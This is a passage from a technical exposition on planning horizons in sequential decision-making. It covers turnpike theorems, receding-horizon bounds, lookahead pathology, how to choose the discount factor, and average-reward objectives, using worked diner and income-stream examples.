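Most of this research concerns problems with a similarly simple structure. Chand, Hsu and Sethi (2002), in *Forecast, Solution, and Rolling Horizons in Operations Management Problems*, classified over 200 papers and found that most deal with inventory, production planning, capacity expansion, machine replacement and warehousing.

### Plans that share their early part

The diner's best plans show a related pattern. With γ = 0.95 and pizza the night before, they are:

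- for two evenings: pasta, pizza
- for three: pasta, pizza, pizza
- for four: pasta, pizza, pasta, pizza
- for five: pasta, pizza, pasta, pizza, pizza

They all follow the endless alternation, except perhaps on the last evening. Economists call this pattern a turnpike, after the toll road that travellers on a long journey join early and leave only near their destination.

Shapiro (1968), in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, proved that in every discounted Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, the first action of a long enough plan is also optimal for an endless future. He gave an upper bound on how long the plan needs to be.

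A limited lookahead can be long enough because distant steps carry little weight. With geometric weights and rewards between 0 and 1, a search of H steps underestimates the normalised value of every option by at most γᴴ, the share of the total weight that falls after step H. Let Δ be the normalised value that the agent loses if it takes the second-best action now and acts optimally afterwards. If γᴴ is smaller than Δ, the error is too small to make a worse action look better than the best one, so the search finds the right first action.

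Piunovskiy (2021) gives a similar short proof in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*. He allows any estimate of value at the end of the plan, so the errors can be positive or negative and must stay below half the gap.

For the diner, choosing pizza tonight and acting optimally afterwards loses 0.0072 of normalised value. By the argument above, a search of 97 evenings is certain to find the right dish, but every search of two evenings or more also finds it. The bound is so loose because it allows for all the rewards beyond the search favouring the wrong dish, which doesn't happen here.

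The turnpike result also helps when the agent doesn't know when the problem will end. If the end time has no upper limit, the agent has no last step from which to work backwards. *Markov Decision Processes with Random Horizon* (1996) handles this by finding a turnpike length, solving the problem over that length, and replanning as time passes.

The proof leaves room for ties. Suppose an agent must choose once between two streams of income. The first pays 1 at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. The second pays 2/3 at step 1, and then 1 at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. With γ = 0.5, their discounted totals are:

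| Steps computed | First stream | Second stream | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | first |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.17 | second |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.17 | first |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.29 | second |
| No limit | 1.33 | 1.33 | either |

With γ = 0.5, the choice switches at every depth, so there is no forecast horizon. The switching does no harm, because the two streams are worth the same. With γ = 0.51, the second stream is slightly better, and the choice settles on it from a depth of 8 steps. With γ = 0.5001, the choice settles at 14 steps, and the required depth grows without limit as γ approaches 0.5.

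*Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that almost every finite Markov decision process has discount factors near which the required length grows without limit. It warns practitioners against choosing a window's length from a single estimate of the discount factor. The warning matters if the agent must find the exact optimum. But in the example, the length grows because the two streams become almost equally good, which also means that picking the wrong one loses little (about 0.3% of the total at γ = 0.51).

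A designer who can tolerate a small loss may therefore prefer a looser standard. *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) defines a forecast horizon as ε-sufficient if every window at least that long loses at most ε compared with planning without a limit. By this standard, one step is enough for the two streams at γ = 0.5, however small ε is.

Without discounting, even this may fail. The first stream then leads by 1/3 at every odd depth and the second by 2/3 at every even depth. Piunovskiy proves a weaker turnpike theorem for undiscounted problems. Long plans begin with actions that maximise the average reward, provided that lengthening the plan by one step eventually adds the same amount from every starting state. Environments that run in cycles can violate this condition.

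### What a moving window can lose

In a Markov decision process with geometric weights and no negative rewards, errors don't pile up when an agent replans at every step and carries out only the first action of each plan. Suppose the agent's best plan for the next H steps has a value of v. One step later, the agent can still follow the rest of that plan, and its window includes one more step, whose reward can't be negative. Its new plan is therefore at least as good as what was left of the old one. The same holds at every later step, so on average the agent receives at least v in total. Since v is within γᴴ of the best possible value, so is the agent's result. For γ = 0.95 and H = 90, the loss is at most 1%.

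An agent that weights rewards equally at every step has no such guarantee, as the waiting example showed. With γ below 1, each delay lowers the value of the planned reward, so the agent can't maintain that value without collecting the reward.

Similar results exist for other settings. *Stochastic control up to a hitting time* (2008) estimates the loss from replanning in tasks that end when the system reaches a target. For undiscounted problems, *Average cost optimal control under weak ergodicity hypotheses* (2019) gives conditions under which a long enough window keeps the system stable, and further conditions under which the average cost approaches its minimum.

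### Estimating the value beyond the window

The search described so far ignores everything after step H. An agent can instead estimate the value of the situation it would reach at step H, as a chess program does when it scores a position. If the estimate were perfect, searching one step ahead would be enough to choose the best action.

*On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives a bound that contains both the depth and the quality of the estimate. Let e be the largest error of the estimate in any state. The loss from replanning over H steps is then at most proportional to

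γᴴ · e

The constant is easy to find. At each decision, the search may overrate the action it picks by γᴴe and underrate the best action by the same amount, so a single decision loses at most 2γᴴe. Adding up these losses over all future steps, with geometric weights, gives a total of at most 2γᴴe/(1 − γ). The next table shows how many steps keep this below 0.01 when γ = 0.95:

| Largest error of the estimate | Steps needed |
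|---|---|
| 1 | 162 |
| 0.1 | 117 |
| 0.01 | 72 |
| 0.001 | 28 |

(An estimate of zero everywhere needs only 90 steps, even though its error can be as large as 1, because it never errs upward.)

Halving the error lowers the bound as much as adding 13.5 steps, the effective horizon before rounding.

Adding 13.5 steps can require far more computation. An agent with A actions has Aᴴ sequences of H actions to compare, so each extra step multiplies the work by A. With four actions, there are about 270 million sequences of 14 steps and more than 10⁵⁴ sequences of 90. For the same agent, halving the error of the estimate saves 13.5 steps, which reduces the work by a factor of about 130 million.

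The work grows more slowly when different sequences lead back to the same few states, because the agent can then work backwards and compute each state once per step. The diner has two states and two dishes, so a plan for 90 evenings takes 360 small calculations, although there are about 10²⁷ possible menus. Exhaustive search is for agents that can't list their states this way, such as chess programs.

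Engineers call planning over a moving window receding-horizon control, or model predictive control. *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method* (2018) studies it for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and describes the choice of the end-of-window cost as a key issue. In these systems, a long optimal plan spends most of its time near a steady regime, called a turnpike. The turnpike is one source of good estimates of the cost beyond the window, which allow the agent to use a short window.

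### How few steps many benchmarks need

A much cruder estimate often works as well. Laidlaw and colleagues' search procedure scores the end of its window by playing at random from there to the end of the episode. They tested it on 155 deterministic environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the video-game benchmark Procgen and 33 from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In about two-thirds of them, searching one step ahead was enough, so an agent behaved optimally by always taking the action with the highest average reward under random play afterwards.

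Random play can give a useful estimate even though a random player is bad, because the estimate only needs to rank the available actions correctly. An action that makes a random player more likely to win often does the same for a skilled player.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with an "effective planning window", the smallest number of steps that gives optimal behaviour if the agent ignores all later rewards. Their own measure, which adds the search depth to a term for the number of random runs, was smaller in 82% of the environments. Some examples:

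| Environment | Steps per episode | Effective planning window | Search depth with random play | Upper bound on their measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 15 | 15 | 1 | 8.2 |
| *Freeway* | 50 | 44 | 1 | 8.1 |
| DoorKey, 16 × 16 | 100 | 29 | 1 | 14.1 |
| Maze, exploration level | 100 | 76 | 1 | 40.3 |
| *Breakout* | 100 | 75 | 74 | 87.0 |
| *Pong* | 100 | 25 | 42 | 70.1 |

In *Freeway*, an agent that ignores later rewards must look 44 steps ahead, and with three actions there are about 10²¹ sequences of that length. If it estimates later rewards by playing randomly, it needs to look only one step ahead, and the number of runs is manageable. A short lookahead can still require a lot of computation. One step is also enough in the maze, but random play reaches the goal so rarely that estimating its value takes an enormous number of runs.

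The measure also predicts how hard an environment is for PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a neural network. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with actual training time, compared with 0.69 for the effective planning window. Half of its predictions were within a factor of 31 of the actual time, while for the planning window that factor was about 110,000.

These environments are easier than the full games. Laidlaw and colleagues cut the episodes to between 10 and 200 steps so that they could list every state, and in most Atari games one step lasts half a second. They also tried one-step search on seven full-length Atari games, which were still deterministic and ran for up to 27,000 steps. The search beat both PPO and DQN, another common algorithm, in two games, and one of them in three more.

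Randomness doesn't seem to change the lookahead needed by much. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) modifies 155 environments so that each step has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. More than half still needed only one step of search to reach at least 95% of the best possible result, and many others needed two to five.

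### When deeper search makes decisions worse

*Pong* is an exception in the table above, because a misleading estimate of later rewards can be worse than none. An agent that ignores everything after 25 steps plays optimally, but one that uses random play to estimate the value of the state at the end of its lookahead needs 42 steps.

A poor estimate can also make a deeper search worse than a shallow one. With γ = 0.95, the second of the two income streams from the earlier example is better by about 1.5%. An agent that looks two steps ahead chooses it, but one that looks 23 steps ahead chooses the first. At an odd depth, the window ends just after a payment from the first stream and just before one from the second, which the agent values at zero. This is compatible with the bound γᴴe, which limits how bad a decision can be at each depth but doesn't guarantee that decisions improve with every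 extra step.

The effect is much stronger in some two-player games, where researchers discovered it in the early 1980s. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes how Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial games in which each final position is independently set as a win or a loss. They used minimax search, which assumes that each player always picks the move that is best for them, and found that searching deeper led to worse moves in these games.

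A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each position offers two moves, a player who can win always has exactly one winning move, and the program misjudges 10% of the positions it scores, independently and at every depth. If a position is lost, both moves from it are bad. The program must judge both correctly to recognise this, so its error rate rises from 10% to 19%. Errors at winning positions barely fall, to 9%, because the program depends on recognising the single good move. Repeating this calculation gives the chance of choosing the right move:

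| Moves searched | Chance of the right move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 6 | 67% |

Discounting doesn't help, because only the final result counts and an error six moves ahead matters as much as one at the next move.

Chess programs nevertheless play better when they search deeper, so some assumption in the calculation must not hold in chess. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, a 2010 study by Nau and colleagues reduced the proposed explanations to three factors. Deeper search is most likely to worsen play when positions have many possible moves, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluation distinguishes only a few levels of quality. In most real games, a strong position leads mainly to other strong positions, so the program's scores for them support each other. Nau and colleagues did find that deeper search worsened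 play in certain parts of chess and in variants of the board game kalah.

Independent values may not be the only cause. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (posted online in 2013 but written earlier), Abramson points to games in which every win lies at the same depth. Deeper search made his program worse with an evaluation function that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with one that recognised wins at various levels. Each recognised win replaces an uncertain score with a correct one, which fits the calculation above, where no result is certain before the end.

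Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether newer search methods have the same weakness. They studied UCT, the most common form of Monte-Carlo tree search, which builds its tree one position at a time and scores each position by the average result of the runs that pass through it. They invented games with an adjustable "critical rate", the probability that a move other than the best one gives up a win. To check how realistic these games were, they used the chess program Stockfish to judge about 20,000 positions in each of several samples. In 40% to 50% of the positions, more than 90% of the alternative moves changed the expected winner.

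In games with a critical rate of 1, UCT can provably get worse with more search, even if it scores every position perfectly. Far down the tree, wins and losses are mixed in nearly the same proportions after a good move as after a bad one, so the two moves' average scores become similar. The proof requires an extreme setting, though. With a budget of 1,000 positions, the constant that controls exploration must be above 8,500, while the scores are only +1 or −1, so the search almost ignores its own results. Experiments in which UCT showed the effect in a range of these games are better evidence for ordinary use.

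Bulitko and colleagues had reported the effect in single-agent problems as early as 2003, so it doesn't depend on having an opponent.

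## Discounting at a constant rate and the choice of the constant

Geometric discounting keeps an agent's plans stable even when the task has no known end, but the designer must choose the discount factor γ. Agents with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.999 can make opposite choices in the same environment, so the designer needs a reason for choosing one value over the other.

### Survival, interest and axioms

One reason to discount is that the agent may not survive to collect later rewards. Suppose it is certain to be running at step 1, and after each step it keeps running with probability γ, whatever it does. Once it stops, it gets nothing more. To collect the reward at step t, it must survive t − 1 times in a row, which has a probability of γ to the power t − 1. Its expected total of plain, undiscounted rewards is therefore

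r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If an agent has a fixed probability γ of continuing after each step, the probability that it is still running after t steps is γ^t, which is also the weight that discounting by γ gives to a reward t steps ahead. An agent that maximizes the expected sum of its rewards before it stops therefore makes the same choices as one that never stops and discounts by γ.

When discounting represents the chance of failure, the failure rate determines γ. A machine with a 1% chance of breaking down after each step has γ = 0.99. Its expected lifetime is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps, which is the quasi-horizon. Its median lifetime is 69 steps, which is the effective horizon.

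The derivation fails if the machine wears out, if its actions affect its chance of survival, or if nobody knows the failure rate. If the agent's model of the environment already includes breakdowns, discounting counts the same risk twice, and the machine plans as though γ were 0.98.

Lattimore and Hutter mention fixed interest rates as another reason to discount at a constant rate. If money earns interest at a rate i per step, a payment at the next step is worth 1/(1 + i) of the same payment now. At 5% a year, γ is 0.952 per year. An agent that manages money can set γ from the market interest rate. But the argument only covers rewards that someone can save or lend, and the diner can't do either with the enjoyment of tonight's pizza.

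Lattimore and Hutter credit the economist Paul Samuelson with introducing the discounted utility model in 1937. The model takes a weighted sum of utility over time, and a market interest rate doesn't determine those weights.

A third approach derives the discounted sum from axioms about preferences. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with the first such derivation, in 1960. Under his stationarity axiom, if two futures begin with the same outcome, removing it and moving the rest forward doesn't change which future is better. Koopmans also assumed some impatience, so that outcomes in the near future still matter when time has no end.

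Axioms of this kind show that a stable planner has some discount factor, but they don't determine its value. Pitis proves that preferences based on any fixed γ below 1 satisfy his seven axioms, so 0.5 and 0.999 are equally rational by that standard. To find the value, a designer has to ask people about their preferences. For example, if someone is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 ten steps later, then 2γ¹⁰ = 1, so γ ≈ 0.933.

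Many designers choose γ by trial and error. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) describes it as a "typically unphysical" setting that designers must tune for the best performance. It adds that researchers usually judge the resulting agents by their total or average reward, which isn't the quantity the agents were trained to maximise. Used this way, γ is part of the learning method rather than part of what anyone wants from the agent. A designer may even lower it to reduce the errors caused by a poor model.

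### How long an agent will wait

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of R after d more steps, and nothing else depends on the choice. Waiting is worth γᵈR, so it pays only if

γ > R^(−1/d)

The next table gives this threshold for several delays.

| Delay in steps | Reward 1.1 times as large | Reward 2 times as large | Reward 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9905 | 0.933 | 0.794 |
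| 100 | 0.99905 | 0.993 | 0.977 |
| 1,000 | 0.999905 | 0.9993 | 0.998 |

For a long delay d, 1 − γ can be at most about (ln R)/d, so a delay ten times longer requires γ to be about ten times closer to 1.

The longest worthwhile wait for a doubled reward is ln 2/ln(1/γ) steps, which is the effective horizon before rounding. With γ = 0.99, an agent will wait 68 steps for twice the reward, but not 69, and up to 229 steps for ten times the reward.

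The threshold holds only if the agent misses no other rewards while it waits. If it could collect a reward of 1 at every step instead of waiting ten steps for a single reward of 2, no γ would make waiting worthwhile.

Small changes in γ have a large effect on value when γ is close to 1. Pitis notes that raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by more than 10%, from 100 to about 111 times the reward per step. Few people could say which of these two values of γ describes their own preferences. It is probably easier to ask how long they would wait for a doubled reward, which is about 69 steps for γ = 0.990 and 77 for γ = 0.991.

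### Step length

The right γ also depends on how long a step lasts. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) defines discounting in continuous time, where a cost that is τ units of time away has a weight of e^(−βτ). The rate β refers to time and not to steps. If one step lasts Δ units of time, the discount factor per step is

γ = e^(−βΔ)

Halving the step length therefore replaces γ with its square root, so 0.99 becomes about 0.995.

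Suppose a robot acts once a second with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so half of the total weight it gives to future rewards falls within the next 69 seconds. If an engineer upgrades it to act twice a second but leaves γ unchanged, half of the weight falls within 35 seconds. Before the upgrade, the robot would wait a minute for a reward twice as large as one it could take immediately, because the delayed reward is worth 2 × 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 1.09 times as much after discounting. After the upgrade, the same wait takes 120 steps and the delayed reward is worth 0.60 times as much, so the robot takes the smaller reward at once.

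If an engineer doubles a robot's rate from one step a second to two, γ must rise from 0.99 to 0.995 to keep the robot's preferences the same. If the robot earns rewards at a steady rate per second, the engineer must also halve the reward for each step. The same preferences require a γ of 0.999 at ten steps a second and 0.547 at one step a minute. Pitis compares this with interest rates, which are higher per year than per month. Readers can therefore tell little from a published γ about how far ahead an agent plans unless they also know how long its steps are.

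### Hutter's objection to a fixed time scale

Hutter argues that geometric discounting only appears to remove the need to choose a horizon. His argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows beforehand how long a general-purpose agent will run, so planning to a known end means inventing a last step m.
2. Geometric discounting removes m but introduces a time scale of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is just as arbitrary.
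3. For every horizon, there is a task that needs a longer one.
4. An agent with a fixed γ will therefore act badly in some tasks, and the theory doesn't tell its designer which γ to choose.

A designer who sets the discount factor γ to 0.95 has in effect chosen a planning horizon of roughly 20 steps. Hutter made the same point in 2003, writing that "every damping introduces a time scale".

Hutter supports the third step by comparing two games. A horizon of 5 is enough for noughts and crosses, where neither player makes more than five moves, but not for chess, where a game often lasts dozens of moves. The thresholds above give a general proof, since they show that whatever γ is, an agent will refuse a doubled reward if the delay is long enough.

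The chess example is more convincing for a strict cutoff than for geometric weights. With γ = 0.8, the time scale is 5 moves, and a win 40 moves away has a weight of about 0.0001. If a win is worth 1 and every other result is worth 0, an agent that could compute the whole game would prefer a slow win to no win, because that weight is still above zero.

The discount factor γ affects how the agent trades speed against certainty. With γ = 0.8, it prefers a 50% chance of winning now to a certain win four moves later, because the later win is worth only 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 times as much as an immediate one. In practice, the agent's estimates also contain errors, which can easily be larger than the value of a distant win discounted to 0.0001.

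The fourth step holds when a designer has picked γ for convenience, but not when γ reflects a real chance of stopping. An agent with a 1% chance of stopping after each step is right to refuse to wait 100 steps for a doubled reward, because it has only a 37% chance of surviving to collect it. The objection matters most for Hutter's own project, an agent for all computable environments with no parameters to adjust. Someone who designs an agent for a single task can choose γ to suit that task.

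### Leaving time preference to the environment

Legg and Hutter faced the same problem when they defined a measure of machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their measure adds up how well an agent does in every computable environment, giving simpler ones more weight. They wanted a single measure, and including γ would have produced a different one for each value of γ.

Legg and Hutter point out that discounting keeps the total reward finite and determines how much early rewards count compared with late ones. Their alternative, first proposed in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, is to allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's value is then the undiscounted expected sum of its rewards, and each environment has its own time preference built into the rewards.

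In one example, the agent receives a reward of 2^(−k) at step k if its action differs from its previous one. Because the reward halves at every step, an undiscounted agent has the same incentives as one with γ = 0.5 that receives a constant reward. Another environment could give a reward of 0.001 for each of the first thousand steps, with the last counting as much as the first. The agent has to plan well on both time scales.

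Lattimore and Hutter call this approach elegant and note that it allows far more complex preferences about time than a list of discount weights can express. The rewards can also reflect the risk of delay. But they add that an explicit discount gives the person controlling the agent a direct way to adjust how short-sighted it is. Without one, that person would have to change the rewards.

It is also unclear why an environment's total reward should be limited. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* suggests that the limit is fairly natural for an artificial game such as chess, because the designer can include it in the rules. For other environments, the paper considers treating reward as part of the agent, since reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the environment's state. The limit would then be part of the agent's goals.

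A limit on total reward doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. The waiting example gives a single reward, which is always less than 1, so it meets Legg and Hutter's condition. But without discounting, stopping one step later is always better, so no stopping step is best. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build the best agent, but not for a measure of intelligence, because every policy still has a definite value.

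Negative rewards require a further condition. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023), which also leaves discounting to the environments, gives the example of an environment whose rewards alternate between −1 and 1 forever. The sum of these rewards does not converge, so no agent has a value in that environment. The paper therefore admits only environments in which every agent has a value between −1 and 1.

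The approach proved hard to use in a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, ran agents in environments generated by random computer programs and could not tell whether a program would respect the limit. They considered geometric discounting, which would let them end a trial once the remaining rewards could hardly affect the result. But it would give the least weight to the late steps, when an agent has learnt the most. With γ = 0.99, all the steps after the first thousand together have only 0.004% of the total weight. They chose instead to use fixed-length trials in which all steps counted equally.

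### A discount factor that depends on the situation

Pitis keeps the discount factor but lets it vary with the agent's state and action. His main example is a person who walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Suppose the walker values the possible futures as follows:

| Future | Value |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 |
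| Stay on the high path | 50 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 |
| From the middle path, jump down at once | 80 |
| From the middle path, take one more step and then jump | 70 |
| From the high path, jump down twice in a row | 70 |
| From the high path, take one more step and then jump twice | 60 |

These preferences look reasonable, but no fixed γ can reproduce them. One step on the middle path followed by a future worth 80 is worth 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step on the high path must be 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is therefore larger by 10(1 − γ) per step. Staying on a path forever is worth its reward per step times 1/(1 − γ), so staying on the middle path must be worth 10 more than staying on the high path, whatever γ is, but the walker prefers the high path by 50.

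The conflict disappears if each kind of step has its own discount factor. Pitis uses 0.5 for steps along the high path, 0.875 for steps along the middle path and 0.9 for all other steps. With suitable rewards, these factors reproduce all seven values.

His seven axioms lead to this more general form. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth is that actions the agent will never get to take don't matter. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank its later plans the same way just before and just after an action. The seventh is that, as n grows, the value of following one plan for n steps and then switching to another approaches the value of never switching.

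Under the first four axioms, two scales of value that rank all lotteries over plans in the same way can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. By dynamic consistency, this applies to the agent's values before and after an action. If U is the value of a future, taking action a in state s and then following a plan is therefore worth

r(s, a) + γ(s, a) × the expected U of the plan from the next state

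The constant is the reward and the factor is the discount, which the axioms allow to vary between actions. Strotz's result doesn't rule this out, because it covers only weights that depend on distance in time.

The survival argument suggests letting the discount factor vary by action. If a robot survives an ordinary step with probability 0.999 but a road crossing with probability 0.95, those probabilities can serve as the discount factors for the two actions.

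Pitis allows discount factors above 1 for some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. In a variant of the cliff example, a step on the high path has a factor of 1.2, but the walker trips half the time and slides down to the middle path. Since the walker is almost certain to trip eventually, the plan still has a finite value of 182.5.

A proof by Pitis partly supports the fixed factor. For any γ below 1, one can choose rewards so that the best policy stays best and keeps its true value. But choosing those rewards requires knowing the best policy's value from every state. The resulting values can also rank inferior policies in the wrong order, as they do for the high and middle paths. This matters because most agents never find the best policy and have to choose between inferior ones.

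State-dependent discount factors are also harder to choose, because the designer needs one for every state and action. Pitis suggests that asking people about long-run quantities, such as how often they expect to reach each state, may be easier than asking about individual factors. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) takes up his question for preferences over whole histories of observations and actions. *AdaGamma* (2026) proposes state-dependent discounting so that learning agents can adapt their time scale.

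### Continuing tasks and approximate policies

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, reject discounting for a large class of problems. They consider continuing tasks, which aren't divided into episodes, such as routing internet traffic or controlling the temperature in a data centre. They assume that the agent has too many states to store a separate decision for each one, so it must use function approximation, a compact formula such as a neural network, which can't represent every policy.

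A policy is usually called optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. In a finite Markov decision process, such a policy always exists when the agent can represent every policy. If the agent can represent only some policies, one may be better in some states and another in others, and this definition gives no way to choose between them.

The dinner example shows how this happens. Suppose the diner can't remember last night's dish and can only choose a fixed probability of having pizza. The best probability depends on the state from which one judges the policy:

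| Objective | Judged after pizza | Judged after pasta |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted value, γ = 0.5 | 87.5% | 100% |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.95 | 81.6% | 84.2% |
| Average reward | 81.25% | 81.25% |

After pasta, pizza gives a reward of 1.0 tonight and pasta again gives only 0.1, so a higher probability of choosing pizza looks better. Under discounting, no single probability is best in both states. The average reward doesn't depend on the starting state, so using it to compare probabilities gives the same best choice for both.

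Naik and colleagues consider repairing the definition by averaging the discounted values over states. Weighting each state by the share of time the agent spends there gives the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so the discount factor has no effect on which policy is best. Weighting each state by how likely the agent is to start there makes γ matter, but the agent may never see those states again. Naik and colleagues conclude that designers should maximise the average reward directly.

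Common learning algorithms don't maximise either of these averages. They choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, so γ still changes what they do. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can go left for an immediate reward of 1 or right for a reward of 2 after five steps. If the two rewards differ only in size and in this five-step delay, the agent goes right only if γ exceeds about 0.871.

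The argument is weaker when γ is a real survival probability. An agent that starts in a known state and may stop after any step has a well-defined objective, the expected total reward before it stops. Early steps deserve more weight because the agent is more likely to reach them. The disagreement between states can also be small. At γ = 0.95, a diner who uses 81.6% after pasta instead of 84.2% loses about 0.0005 of normalised value, though at γ = 0.5 the corresponding loss is about 0.04.

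Another reply is that discounting approximates average reward well if γ is close enough to 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) uses this to justify testing discounted algorithms and scoring them by average reward. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) likewise replaces the average-reward problem with a discounted one that has a carefully chosen γ.

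Naik and colleagues anticipated this reply. They answer that the required γ depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the agent doesn't know beforehand, and that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adds that approximate methods may fail when the difference in value between the best action and the next best becomes too small. For the diner who remembers having pizza last night, this difference in normalised value falls from 0.0072 at γ = 0.95 to 0.0015 at γ = 0.99. The value itself stays at about 0.75, so estimates must be roughly five times more accurate to identify the right dish.

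Some researchers have since followed the advice to use average reward. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) uses it for simulated pricing agents, citing Naik and colleagues' argument as the reason. *EVAL* (2025) reports that earlier studies found average-reward algorithms better than discounted ones at controlling simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. These results support the method in practice, but they don't show that a discounted objective is meaningless.

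Average reward has its own difficulties. With discounting and a table of values, each full round of updates shrinks the largest error in the agent's estimates by at least a factor of γ, so the estimates converge from any starting point. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) notes that average-reward updates have no such property under any measure of error, and that their theory is less developed. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) points out that the average may not exist without further assumptions, and that it does not show which states are better. For example, a diner who alternates the two dishes averages 0.75 whether last night's dish was pizza or pasta, but gets the better meal tonight if it was pasta.

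## Planning without any limit

Planning to a known end or with a fixed discount factor γ requires someone to choose a number. An agent could avoid that choice by planning for an endless future in which every step counts equally. The total reward is then usually infinite, so the agent needs another way to compare its options. It can check which action the best plans settle on as the lifetime grows, compare average reward per step, or let γ approach 1.

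### An action for arbitrarily long lifetimes

In 2003, Hutter proposed a rule that always selects an action, provided that the agent has finitely many to choose from. For every possible lifetime m, the agent finds the action that is best now if it will stop at step m. It then forms a set of the actions that are best for some lifetime of at least 100 steps, another for at least 1,000 steps, and so on. Each set lies inside the one before it and none is empty, so with finitely many actions, at least one must belong to every set. The agent takes any such action. For any number of steps, that action is best for some lifetime at least that long.

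If the best action stops changing once the planning horizon m is large enough, only that action qualifies. The values don't have to converge, so the rule also covers environments in which the total reward grows without limit.

In the dinner example, the rule can permit pizza every night, for an average of 0.6 per evening instead of 0.75. Suppose the diner had pizza last night and doesn't discount. With an even number of evenings left, starting with pasta is better by 0.3. With three evenings left, "pasta, pizza, pizza" and "pizza, pasta, pizza" both total 2.1, because they contain the same three rewards in a different order. The same tie occurs for every larger odd number. If the diner breaks ties in favour of pizza, then pizza is the chosen dish for arbitrarily long lifetimes, so the rule permits it tonight and, by the same reasoning, every night after. Each of these dinners begins a best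 plan for some long lifetime, but no single lifetime has a best plan that includes them all.

A better way of breaking ties would fix this. Hutter's own reason for distrusting the rule is an example without any ties.

### The immortal agent that never rests

In this example, an agent that works for √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday, so ten days of work allow 100 days of holiday. A day of holiday gives a reward of 1 and a day of work gives nothing.

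If the agent knows it will live for m days, its best plan is to work for s days and then rest for s², where s + s² = m. For m = 110, it works for 10 days and rests for 100. Splitting the work into shorter periods is worse, because the length of the rest grows with the square of the time worked. An agent that repeatedly works for 2 days and rests for 4 spends only two-thirds of its life resting, or about 73 days out of 110.

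| Lifetime in days | Work in the best plan | Rest in the best plan | Rest with blocks of 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 73 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 6,733 |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 667,333 |

For each finite lifetime, the best plan is sensible. But the day on which the agent stops working moves further away as the lifetime grows. On any day k, an agent that will live for at least k + k² days should still be working. So all sufficiently long lifetimes agree that the agent should work on day 1, on day 2 and on every later day. Hutter's rule leaves no other choice, and the agent works forever for a total reward of zero. (Hutter titled the example "Immortal agents are lazy", although this agent never takes a day off.)

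No policy could do worse, and some do much better. An agent could work for 1 day and rest for 1, then work for 2 and rest for 4, then work for 3 and rest for 9, and so on. After ten rounds it would have rested on 385 of 440 days, and the share of days it rests approaches 100% as the rounds continue.

Hutter traces the failure to an environment that is "highly nonlocal in time". Today's reward can depend on what the agent did arbitrarily long ago, and each extra day of work adds more holiday than the one before. For example, an eleventh day of work raises the holiday from 100 days to 121. If the employer never granted more than 100 days at once, an eleventh day would add nothing, and the best long plans would repeat 10 days of work and 100 of rest, however long the lifetime.

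Hutter conjectured that the limit gives correct behaviour in environments where distant times are less entangled, but he described this condition only loosely. He was also unsure how much the horizon matters for his general-purpose agent. A huge lifetime with a simple description, such as 2 to the power 2¹⁶, might be good enough, or the horizon might be a central problem for planning.

### Average reward

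The immortal agent fails because Hutter's rule finds the best plan for each lifetime and then lets the lifetime grow. The agent can reverse this order by first calculating the average reward each policy would earn if followed forever, and then comparing the averages. By this measure, working forever scores 0 and the policy with growing rounds scores 1.

However, the rewards from any finite number of evenings do not affect the long-run average. A diner who orders pizza for the first thousand evenings and alternates after that still averages 0.75. The diner can repeatedly postpone alternating by another thousand evenings, and each new plan still averages 0.75. In the waiting example, which offers a single reward of k/(k + 1), every policy averages 0, including the one that never stops.

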